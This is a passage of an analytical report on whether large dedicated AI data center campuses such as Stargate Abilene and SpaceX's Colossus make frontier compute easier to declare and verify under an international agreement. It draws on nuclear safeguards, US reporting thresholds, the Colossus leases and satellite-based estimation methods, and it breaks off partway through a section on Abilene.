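# Whether dedicated gigawatt-scale AI campuses make frontier compute easier to declare and verify

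## Gigawatt campuses, cloud regions and what a declaration has to establish

AI companies train and run their systems on specialized chips, housed by the tens of thousands in data centers. One way to limit or monitor advanced AI is to account for those chips. Each state or company in an agreement would submit a declaration, a formal statement of what computing capacity ("compute") it has, where the machines are, who controls them and what they are used for. Another party would then check it. No such system exists yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one would need.

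Since 2024 developers have also begun building very large campuses, the biggest of which use about as much electricity as a city. It is not obvious that a few enormous sites are easier to declare and check than many ordinary ones. The question matters now because people inside the industry called for a slower pace in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a staff statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the developer Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for pacing the most advanced development and coordinating with China on safety.

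### Measuring AI compute

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (the owner of the Colossus sites in Memphis) mostly buy theirs from Nvidia. Google uses its own design, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. These chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips at a site is a poor measure of its computing power.

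The usual remedy is to express computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of large AI data centers, uses this unit throughout. Its *Methodology* multiplies the number of chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second, then divides by the H100's own figure, 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Eight-bit numbers are imprecise, but as far as Epoch knows, most frontier training runs now use them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the capacity of the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second, or roughly 1.01 million H100e.

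This is an upper limit on what the chips could compute. It doesn't show how heavily they were used in a given month or what they were used for.

Electricity is the other common measure, but a power figure can refer to IT power, which is what the computers alone draw, or facility power, which adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts facility power 20 to 50% higher. A "one-gigawatt campus" may mean either, and anyone who mistakes the facility figure for the IT figure will overstate the computing by the same 20 to 50%. Both figures are also capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

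The overheads are large because AI chips sit so close together. The chips have to exchange data quickly, so manufacturers pack them into tall cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters high, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a non-AI data center commonly draws about 10, according to Epoch AI. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so liquid has to run through metal plates on the chips and pass the heat to water, and large machines outside the building then release it into the air. This cooling equipment matters for verification because it is much of what makes a large site recognizable from above.

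Developers use this capacity to run experiments, train models and run finished models. Experiments test ideas for future models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over a vast amount of data. Running a finished model to produce answers for users is called inference. Operators can move the same chips between all three, so even a perfectly accurate chip count would not show whether anyone had broken an agreement that restricts training but not inference.

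### Where the chips are

A dedicated campus is a group of neighboring data center buildings put up mainly to serve one AI developer. One example is the campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and which was intended for OpenAI. Epoch AI used satellite images and site plans to measure about 3.5 square kilometers of cleared land there. The eight computer buildings cover about a tenth of that land, and much of the rest is for power and cooling equipment, including substations, gas turbines and long rows of chillers. A few thousand people worked on the campus's construction. It is in Texas because power is comparatively easy to get there and distance from users hardly matters. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to go from Texas to New York, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

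"Mainly to serve one developer" describes why a campus was built, but its use can change. By 2026, SpaceXAI was renting out Colossus capacity to rival developers.

A cloud region is a cluster of data centers in which a cloud provider serves many customers with shared equipment. In Ashburn and Sterling, for example, beside Dulles airport outside Washington, data centers crowd into a small area because it is near large populations and has excellent network connections, which improved with each new arrival. Customers rent capacity and need not know which machines in which buildings provide it, and one AI developer's share is not physically separated from the rest. Even the buildings of different companies can be hard to tell apart at first. When Epoch AI looked for a Meta site in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers there too.

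Mixed-use facilities are single data centers that hold AI chips alongside ordinary computing, often for several tenants. Good public descriptions of them are scarce, but Amazon's standard data center shows why they are hard to assess from outside. It has no obvious external cooling fans, yet Epoch AI reports that it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. If the same halls also held rows of ordinary storage and web servers, an outside observer would have little idea how much of the building was used for AI. Epoch expects the design to become less workable as chips draw more power in less space, so the current problem may shrink.

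In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed these as the five largest AI data centers by compute:

| Site | Owner | AI compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 946 |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
| Google Pryor (North) | Google | 637,000 | 473 at most |

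Together they hold about 4.4 million H100e. (The power figure for Pryor is an upper bound, because the site is not among the five largest by power and the fifth largest draws 473 megawatts.) In mid-2024 the leading sites had only about 100,000 H100e each, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since then.

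New Carlisle, in Indiana, has the most power on the list but ranks third in compute. It provides about 790 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2, presumably because Amazon fills its sites with Trainium chips. A declaration in megawatts alone would therefore misrank these sites by compute.

The list also ranks sites by size, which doesn't show whether they are dedicated. Google and Microsoft both develop AI and sell cloud computing, so their ownership of a huge site doesn't establish whom it serves. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if they are not on the same network. That rule is sensible for a database, but a treaty would probably need a stricter one.

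### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares four campuses with a million H100e each. This declaration could mislead an inspector in two ways. It is incorrect if one of the campuses holds 1.3 million, or is training a model when it was declared as serving customers. It is incomplete if all four entries are accurate but an undeclared fifth cluster is running in a converted warehouse. Visiting the four campuses more often will help inspectors find incorrect entries, but may not help them find the fifth cluster at all.

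The distinction between correctness and completeness comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. According to the agency's safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), its work centered on material at declared places until undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in states that had already accepted comprehensive safeguards. In response, the agency began a program in 1993 to strengthen its ability to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model protocol giving inspectors additional legal authority.

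The agency's basic tool for checking the declared part is bookkeeping over a fixed area. In this "material balance area", inspectors can determine how much nuclear material moves in or out in every transfer and, when necessary, how much is inside. Between two stocktakes, the opening stock plus arrivals minus departures should equal the closing stock. The agency calls any gap "material unaccounted for" and tests whether measurement error could explain it. For chips, the area might be a building or a fenced campus, with deliveries and removals as the transfers and a count of the installed chips as the stocktake.

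Inspectors can rely on a plant's material accounts only if they know the plant itself, because a hidden door or an extra process line would make even careful accounts unreliable. States therefore have to send the agency design information (the layout, the flow of material and the accounting procedures), starting as soon as they decide to build. Checking that this information is correct and complete is called design information verification. Inspectors first confirm that a new plant matches its declared design, and they return periodically, with a right to do so that lasts until they have verified its decommissioning. A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, which would probably interest AI developers because they guard their methods closely.

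A well-bounded plant suits this method because material crosses its boundary at a limited number of points. Inspectors can take measurements there and use seals and cameras to make sure nothing bypasses them. The method can also cover scattered stocks, and the IAEA has a "catch-all" material balance area for many small locations in one country. But every location adds another place to visit and another way in and out, and a state with several sites can cheat by "borrowing", which means moving material from one site to another between visits so that inspectors count it twice. The agency counters this by inspecting the sites simultaneously, or nearly so, which takes more people and coordination than inspecting a single site. A count of chips would be open to the same trick because chips are portable.

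Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of knowing roughly how much material matters, for instance 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. An AI agreement would have to choose its own threshold, and that choice would determine which sites need declaring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets its threshold at the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, but notes that a limit in the hundreds of thousands might be practical. The higher threshold would cover mainly big campuses, while the lower one would also include many ordinary cloud buildings.

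Baker and colleagues took an IAEA framework as their starting point and arrived at four things that a verifier has to establish:

- The declared models and their outputs came about in the way the declaration says.
- Those models, with their data and code, have the properties the rules require, such as passing a safety test.
- Known data centers have no unexplained use, so that all their computing adds up.
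- Nobody has a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could serve for a violation.

The first three concern sites that the verifier already knows about. Only the last concerns everything else.

### Two claims about concentration

The argument for dedicated campuses is that they are conspicuous and have clear boundaries. A site of several square kilometers, ringed with chillers and tied to its own substation, shows up in commercial satellite images, and thousands of people from many firms know about it because they built it. Epoch AI concludes that the popular comparison of AI development to the Manhattan Project is somewhat inapt, since a project on this scale would be much harder to keep secret. Once its location is known, the site closely resembles the kind of bounded plant that suits the IAEA's methods, with one perimeter and one set of design documents.

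The opposing claim is that this transparency covers only the compute nobody meant to hide. A company that builds eight giant buildings in open country has accepted that people will see them. A party planning to break an agreement would do the forbidden work somewhere else, where better inspection of Abilene would not find it.

Baker and colleagues make a sharper version of this objection, though about verification in general. A cheat will pick the route least likely to expose it, so the overall chance of detection equals the chance on that route. Suppose, purely for illustration, that inspectors would catch misuse of a declared campus 90% of the time and a hidden cluster 20% of the time. The cheat would use the hidden cluster, so the overall chance of detection would be 20%, even if the figure for the campus rose to 99%. Baker and colleagues note that this rule is a simplification, because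 a cheat might also combine small violations on several routes. On this view, even a large gain in correctness is worth little until completeness improves to match.

I think the objection goes too far if it assumes that the two are unrelated.

However, the features that make declared campuses visible could also help to expose a secret site. If forbidden work needs hundreds of thousands of chips close together, a secret site would need its own chillers and substations. If the work can be split among buildings like Amazon's standard ones, that advantage mostly disappears. Tens of thousands of chips in one unremarkable building would already exceed the lower threshold that Baker and colleagues use, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covers a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity.

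## Where a campus begins and ends, and who answers for it

Inspectors can account for chips only within an agreed boundary. A campus's fence may not be the right one, though it seems the obvious choice, because the machines inside may share a network with machines elsewhere and several companies may control different parts of the site. At both Abilene and Colossus, the division of control changed in 2026 although the fences did not move.

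### The physical boundary

The 10-kilometer rule of thumb that Epoch AI uses takes no account of networks. US officials went the other way in October 2023 and put the network into their definition. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to cover the cluster's existence, its location and its total computing power. Until Commerce chose its own definition, the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) applied this duty to any cluster that met three conditions:

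- Its machines sat together in a single data center.
- Data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively", meaning directly or through one another.
- Their theoretical maximum was 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, marks it as defunct. The definition is still worth examining closely because a treaty would need a similar one.

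The threshold converts to chips by division. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s

The order didn't specify 8-bit operations, though. The H100 handles 16-bit numbers at half the speed, which raises the count to about 101,000. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero, and this lowers the 8-bit count to 25,300. An owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued either way about whether to report them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that excluded the sparse figure and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but didn't specify the number of bits.

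These quibbles make no difference for a gigawatt campus. Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The eight buildings together have 1.02 million H100e, or about 127,000 each, so every building would exceed the threshold alone, even on the 16-bit count. Colossus 2 is about 22 times over the 8-bit threshold, so its owner would have to split it into more than twenty separate data centers to escape the duty to report.

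The wording fails for smaller sites. Suppose a company has two data centers in neighboring towns, each with 40,000 H100s, connected by a fast fiber line. Each site can perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or 79% of the threshold, and together they can perform 1.58 × 10²⁰. Under the 2023 order, the company had nothing to report, even if it used all 80,000 chips on one job, because the chips were not in a single data center. The provision also didn't define "single datacenter", so a company with two buildings this size on the same street could have argued that they were separate data centers.

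The 2024 proposal dropped the single-data-center condition and raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. On a plain reading, the two sites would form one reportable cluster if the line between them was fast enough. But the draft still required "data center networking", and the company could argue that a cable between towns doesn't count. It could also stay under the threshold by running the line at 250 gigabits per second, which may be enough for training methods that exchange data only occasionally.

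The transitive condition creates the opposite problem. If building A connects to B and B to C, all three belong to one cluster. A cloud provider with fast links between its buildings might have had to report a whole region as a single machine, even if no customer could rent it as one.

A case similar to the two-town example arose in Memphis. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles (16 km) away, but ran into signal delays, aging network equipment and a mix of chip generations. At that distance, Colossus 1 counts as separate from the other two under Epoch's rule of thumb. If the connection had worked at full speed, all three would arguably have counted as one cluster under the 2024 wording. The number of sites to declare would then have depended on network engineering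 that nobody could see from outside.

A July 2025 White House order, meant to speed up federal permits, uses electricity instead. It covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI. If that load includes cooling and other overheads, the computers get roughly 67 to 83 megawatts, enough for about 78,000 to 98,000 H100e at Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power. So a 100-megawatt threshold would miss some clusters well above 10²⁰ operations per second. The order's definition would also miss an old data center refitted with AI chips, since the load there isn't new. Builders want to qualify for quick permits, but if a treaty used the same definition to decide which sites to inspect, many would prefer to stay under the threshold.

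A treaty could avoid most of these disputes by making the building the unit of declaration and requiring the owner to list every fast link that leaves it. Inspectors could then add up linked buildings under whatever rule the parties had agreed, and recalculate the total if the rule changed. Concentration helps, mainly because there are fewer boundaries to dispute. Abilene's original campus would need eight entries, while a cloud provider would need far more for the same amount of computing and would have to say how much of each building held AI chips.

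### Abilene and its neighbor

A declaration also needs someone to answer for it, and a large campus can have five candidates: the landowner, the builder, the owner of the chips, the operator who runs the site from day to day, and the user who decides what the chips compute. The builder has the design documents that inspectors would want for design information verification, and the chip owner has purchase records and serial numbers. The operator controls physical access and power, and only the user can say with authority what the machines are doing.

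At Abilene, Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the hardware and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI's database lists Oracle as the owner, meaning the owner of the computers, not necessarily of the land or buildings. Under Executive Order 14110, Crusoe had arguably "developed" the cluster and Oracle had "acquired" it. It is unclear whether OpenAI "possessed" it, because the order didn't settle whether renting counts. OpenAI would have had to report anyway as a developer of very large models, but under a separate duty with its own questions.

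Abilene is one of seven US sites in Stargate, a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Based on 2025 announcements, Epoch AI expects Oracle to own the hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. Several other firms are constructing the buildings. All seven sites are meant for OpenAI's work, so a list of the computing OpenAI uses would include them, but a list of the hardware it owns would not. If Oracle and OpenAI both declared Abilene and nobody matched the entries, the total would be too high by a million H100e.

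OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts of facility power and decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. By April 2026 Microsoft had partnered with Crusoe for the adjacent 900-megawatt site, which brings the combined total with Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts to the 2.1 originally planned. Satellite images would look much the same whether the expansion was for OpenAI or Microsoft, since one builder would be working on neighboring land in both cases.

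The two halves are well within 10 km of each other, so under Epoch's rule they count as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator. That would be the case if Crusoe ends up operating both, with one data center serving OpenAI and Microsoft. They count as two if each half has its own operator and its own chips. An inspector could work with either count as long as the halves are physically separated, with their own entrances and chip inventories. Inspection would be much harder if a single fence enclosed both users and they shared a store of spare chips, because chips could move from one user's inventory to the other's without passing a checkpoint.

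The simplest arrangement is probably for the chip owner to declare the hardware once and for every user to declare what it rents and for what purpose. Inspectors can then check the two declarations against each other. In nuclear safeguards, the state answers to the agency for everything on its territory. An AI agreement would presumably work the same way, with each government imposing these duties through its own law. The Commerce Department thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in the 2024 proposal, which gives some idea of the scale.

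### The Colossus leases

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus to train its Grok models. The business now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Until the spring of 2026 Colossus looked like a plain case of a dedicated campus.

On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, but it gave no price. Two weeks later, SpaceX published a draft prospectus for its stock market listing. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), which covers both Memphis sites, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either party could leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same terms. The passage also states that SpaceX was training its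 own Grok 5 at Colossus 2 at the time, so two rival developers were about to share a campus.

SpaceX described renting out Colossus 1 as a way to earn money from unused capacity. Bloomberg's account of the failed connection suggests another reason, that SpaceX couldn't make the site work well for Grok. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* is consistent with either explanation. It reported that Colossus 1 holds a mixture of H100, H200 and GB200 chips, that SpaceX was moving its training to Colossus 2, and that Anthropic would use Colossus 1 mainly for inference. If owners tend to rent out older campuses once they have newer ones, "dedicated" may often describe only the first couple of years of a site's life.

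More tenants followed within weeks. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs, as The Next Web reported, and described the arrangement as bridge capacity to meet demand for its own AI products. Fortune (2026) calculated that the Anthropic and Google contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total 2025 revenue. Reflection AI, a startup that develops open-source models, was the next tenant. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) put its contract at roughly $6.3 billion by the end of 2029.

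By October Anthropic's own terms had changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a comparison of the two companies' securities filings, found that Anthropic had committed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The 90-day exit remained, but neither side could use it until 2027.

| Tenant | Capacity | Monthly payment | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
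|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (June terms) | About 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion | After the first three months |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs in SpaceX data centers | $920 million from October 2026 | After December 31, 2026 |
| Reflection AI | GB300 systems at Colossus 2 | $150 million from July 2026 | After the first three months |
| Anthropic (October terms) | Full delivery expected in December 2026 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

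Even these unusually detailed disclosures don't show how Colossus 2's capacity is divided. In June, Anthropic had about 325,000 GPUs in total and Colossus 1 held a little over 220,000, so by subtraction about 100,000 of Anthropic's were at Colossus 2. At Abilene's ratio of about 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, those would equal about 250,000 H100e, or nearly a quarter of what Colossus 2 held in late November. But under the October terms, the monthly payment is due to reach about 2.5 times the June figure once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expects in December, so the share may already be out of date. The reported terms also don't specify a site for Google's 110,000 GPUs.

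The number of GPUs Reflection is renting can't be reliably worked out from what it pays. Anthropic's June rate works out at about $3,850 per GPU per month and Google's at about $8,360. Google may be getting newer chips, and its price includes processors and memory, but the difference is large. Reflection's $150 million a month would pay for about 39,000 GPUs at Anthropic's rate and about 18,000 at Google's.

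Public disclosure has also become thinner. In late May the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, asked SpaceX whether it should file the Anthropic agreements themselves. SpaceX answered that it didn't have to, partly because of the short notice period and partly because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". Cape Fear Advisors found that no SpaceX filing since the June prospectus names Anthropic. The third-quarter report attributes 34.5% of revenue only to a "Customer B". *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the Bloomberg report that identified the customer as Anthropic. Securities law protects investors, who can manage without the tenant's name, but inspectors would need it, so a verification agreement would have to include its own right to see the leases.

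### Two specimen declarations

The table below shows a short declaration form completed for Colossus 2 as of late November 2026, using public information, and for an invented cloud region of ordinary size. A real form would have an entry for each building, but a summary is enough to show where the problems arise.

| Field | Colossus 2, Memphis | Shared cloud region (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | One campus, separate from Colossus 1 | Six data centers within 30 km |
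| Hardware owner | SpaceX, through its AI unit | The cloud provider |
| IT power | 946 MW | 240 MW, about 80 MW of it for AI |
| AI compute | 1,112,000 H100e | 90,000 H100e, at most 30,000 in any building |
| Fast links to other sites | To be declared by SpaceX | Among all six, and to other regions |
| Users | SpaceX, Anthropic, Reflection AI, possibly Google | The provider's own teams and 400 customers |
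| Share of each user | Not public | Varies by the hour |
| Main use | Grok training, tenants' work | Whatever customers choose to run |
| Expected changes | More capacity for Anthropic by December, possible exit notices from January | New chips in one building |

Location and power are the easy parts of a declaration for Colossus 2. A campus can't move, and 946 megawatts of computers leave traces that an outsider can compare with the declared number. The cloud region's addresses are just as easy to declare, but its power figure requires judgment. Some halls mix AI chips with ordinary servers, so the provider has to decide how much of the 240 megawatts counts as AI, including how to divide the power for cooling that serves both.

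The boundary can be disputed for both the campus and the cloud, though the problem is more serious for the cloud. No building in the hypothetical cloud region reaches Executive Order 14110's threshold of 50,500 H100e, so the provider would have had nothing to declare under the 2023 wording. Under the 2024 wording, it might have had to declare all 90,000 H100e as one cluster. Colossus 2 exceeds the threshold under either wording, and the only open question is whether other Memphis campuses belong in the same entry.

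A declared figure for computing capacity goes out of date fastest at a campus under construction. In April 2026 Epoch AI put Abilene's working capacity at 250,000 H100e, and by late November its figure was just over a million. Capacity grew by an average of about 110,000 H100e a month, which is more than two reportable clusters' worth under the old order. A form that was accurate at the start of a month would be wrong by the end. An established cloud region's total capacity would probably change more slowly, although its mix of users changes constantly.

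Inspectors need to check even the owner's name regularly. Colossus has gone from xAI to SpaceX, Epoch AI lists the owner as SpaceXAI, and Anthropic's contracts are with an entity called SpaceX.AI LLC. The parent company now calls its AI business "SI", for Super Intelligence. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter, also mentions a possible combination with Tesla, Musk's car company. Each time a new name appears on a form, an inspector has to find out whether control of the site has changed too. Giving each building a permanent identification number, independent of its owner, would remove much of the confusion.

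A leased campus can change users in about the time between two reports. The 2024 proposal called for quarterly notifications, due on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, with plans for the following six months. If an agreement required users to be reported on the same dates, a tenant past its minimum term could give 90 days' notice on April 16 and be out on July 15, and the April statement of plans would have been wrong for the entire quarter. But the notice period could also help inspectors. If owners had to report each new lease, amendment and termination notice on the day it took place, inspectors would usually learn three months ahead that a tenant was leaving, though they might get much less warning of who was moving in.

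For the cloud region, a sensible declaration form would list only customers who held at least a minimum amount of AI capacity for a minimum time, because an hourly list of all 400 customers would not be useful. These thresholds would probably reduce the list to a handful of names, but they rely on the provider to notice when several small accounts belong to the same customer.

### Whether clouds keep better records

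So far the campus has come out ahead on most fields. The best counterargument is that a cloud provider keeps records about its customers that the customers don't control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the general case, proposing that computing providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, with record-keeping as one of their roles. A developer that rents its chips can lie about what it has, but the provider would have to lie as well, because it keeps its own invoices and access logs. A developer that owns its campus and uses all of it keeps both the provider's records and the customer's.

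Executive Order 14110 directed the US Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a very large model with potential for malicious hacking. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Federal Register text lists the records the resellers would have kept: names and addresses, the means and source of payment (including card and account numbers), email and telephone contacts, and the internet addresses and times of each access. The proposed rules covered only foreign customers, so the government would have had no such records on an American developer using an American cloud.

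Records like these would help an inspector. Payment details can connect accounts presented as unrelated, and access times show when a customer was active. The records are weaker evidence of how much computing a customer used for a single purpose, and they don't show what the chips computed.

The Colossus leases complicate the comparison because they break the pattern of one developer per campus, but they also create a second financial record of the campus's use. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what Anthropic and SpaceX told investors about the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic had taken delivery of $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments from a provider it didn't name, and SpaceX had earned $5,028 million from Customer B. Neither filing connects the two figures, and Cape Fear Advisors does not treat the match as proof, but together with Bloomberg's report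 it is fairly convincing. The analysts used only public documents, so inspectors with access to the contracts could make such comparisons routinely.

However, the match is in dollars. A quarter at $5.03 billion is about $1.68 billion a month, which would pay for about 436,000 GPUs at Anthropic's June rate or 200,000 at Google's. Two accurate sets of books can therefore agree on the money to within a percent while the number of chips remains uncertain by a factor of two. Leases that stated chip types and serial numbers would remove this uncertainty, and an agreement could require leases to include them.

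A campus operator may also be unable to show inspectors its tenant's work. The Dallas Express reported that Google's contract with SpaceX lets Google keep ownership of its content, AI models and related data. SpaceX can presumably confirm how many machines it has handed over, but it has no obvious right to open Google's models to an inspector. Ordinary cloud customers would expect the same protection.

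Independence also comes in degrees. As a competitor, SpaceX has little reason to cover for a violation by Anthropic, but it now gets a third of its revenue from Anthropic. Nvidia, which makes the chips that Reflection rents, is also an investor in Reflection, as Constantin pointed out. A cloud provider's records are an independent check only on outside customers, so for the share of its data centers that Google uses itself, its billing records are no more independent than any other owner's.

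The value of the provider's records depends mostly on who is cheating. If a company is deceiving its own government, an independent provider makes the deception much harder, because the government can demand the provider's records and compare them with the company's. But a government that is deceiving its treaty partners can pressure both the provider and the developer to make their records agree. Foreign inspectors might not see those records anyway. The information in the 2024 proposal would have been confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids disclosure unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. An independent cloud provider therefore helps with domestic regulation but much less between rival states, where most of the difficulty of an international agreement lies.

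Even when a campus's owner is its only user, some outside parties know about it. Its builder knows the layout, and a utility that supplies it has meter readings that the developer didn't write. Utility readings are less dependable when a campus generates its own power, as at least three of the seven Stargate sites will do with natural gas plants, because the campus owns the meters for that electricity.

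## Estimating a campus's computing power from outside

Inspectors can start checking a declaration without entering the campus. Epoch AI estimates the power and computing capacity of large sites from satellite images, public records and company statements, so its results are a useful guide to what a treaty partner could learn without permission. A government may be able to learn more, since it has better satellites and intelligence services. But the results may also overstate what can be learned about other sites, because the companies building these ones were mostly publicizing them.

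### Finding and recognizing a site

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a new site with company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media posts. For example, it learned of some Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Knowing only the county, its researchers searched satellite images for a large patch of freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings there and matched them to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

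Satellite images alone might not have been enough to find the campuses. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide by a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch's database, warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to pick out without some idea of where they are. This hardly matters for a gigawatt campus in Texas, because so many people write about it. Analysts would have fewer leads in a country with a controlled press.

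Once they have a candidate, Epoch's researchers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment** stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
- **Backup generators**, mostly diesel, form rows of narrow boxes along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **A substation**, which connects the site to the grid, usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top.

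This description fits American sites best. In China, substations often sit inside a plain rectangular building with only the cables showing, and the Federation's guide notes that they may also be indoors in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Even an American campus can lack one of the three signs. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) could count the chillers in an August 2025 picture of that site, but they found no substation or turbines. xAI was building its power plant nearby, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and running power lines to the campus.

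The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have a resolution of ten meters per pixel, which is enough to see land being cleared and buildings going up. Analysts need a resolution of about 50 centimeters to identify the equipment, and 30 centimeters or better to count the small fans on a chiller. A recent image that sharp costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, which is a burden for a volunteer but not for a government.

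Public records provide some of the details missing from the images. An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists how many there are and the capacity of each. Builders often size the generators to power the whole site at its peak, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI campuses, so the permit may understate the site's power. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Company statements sometimes give the number of chips, which is the most valuable figure.

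### From cooling fans to chips

Because nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, Epoch estimates a site's power from its cooling. Its researchers fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates a unit's capacity to features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Two formulas then convert cooling into power:

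IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computers use. Epoch uses the PUE at peak capacity and, without better evidence, assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient data centers, and 1.4 for others.

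A Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the cooling model. Epoch saw seven cooling towers there, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit put the flow of cooling water at 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. This confirms the estimate of the cooling equipment, though not what the equipment was cooling.

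Getting from power to chips takes another formula:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same machines as the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers the computing equipment outside those machines. For servers without a suitable data sheet, Epoch combines the two into a factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at one kilowatt would need 1.74 kilowatts of IT power. Finally, Epoch converts the number of chips to H100e using their peak 8-bit speed.

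Chip power and chip speed both depend on the chip model, which satellites cannot see. If nobody has disclosed the model, Epoch infers it from estimates of which company bought which chips, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. A wrong guess can cause a large error. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 340 megawatts of IT power and 276,000 H100e for that older campus. An analyst who knew only the power and assumed that the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2 would estimate about 400,000 H100e, which is 45% too high.

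### Working out Abilene

Epoch has six sources for the power capacity of the Abilene campus. Some report power directly, and others come from the cooling and chip models. Their figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch chose 147 as the most trustworthy.

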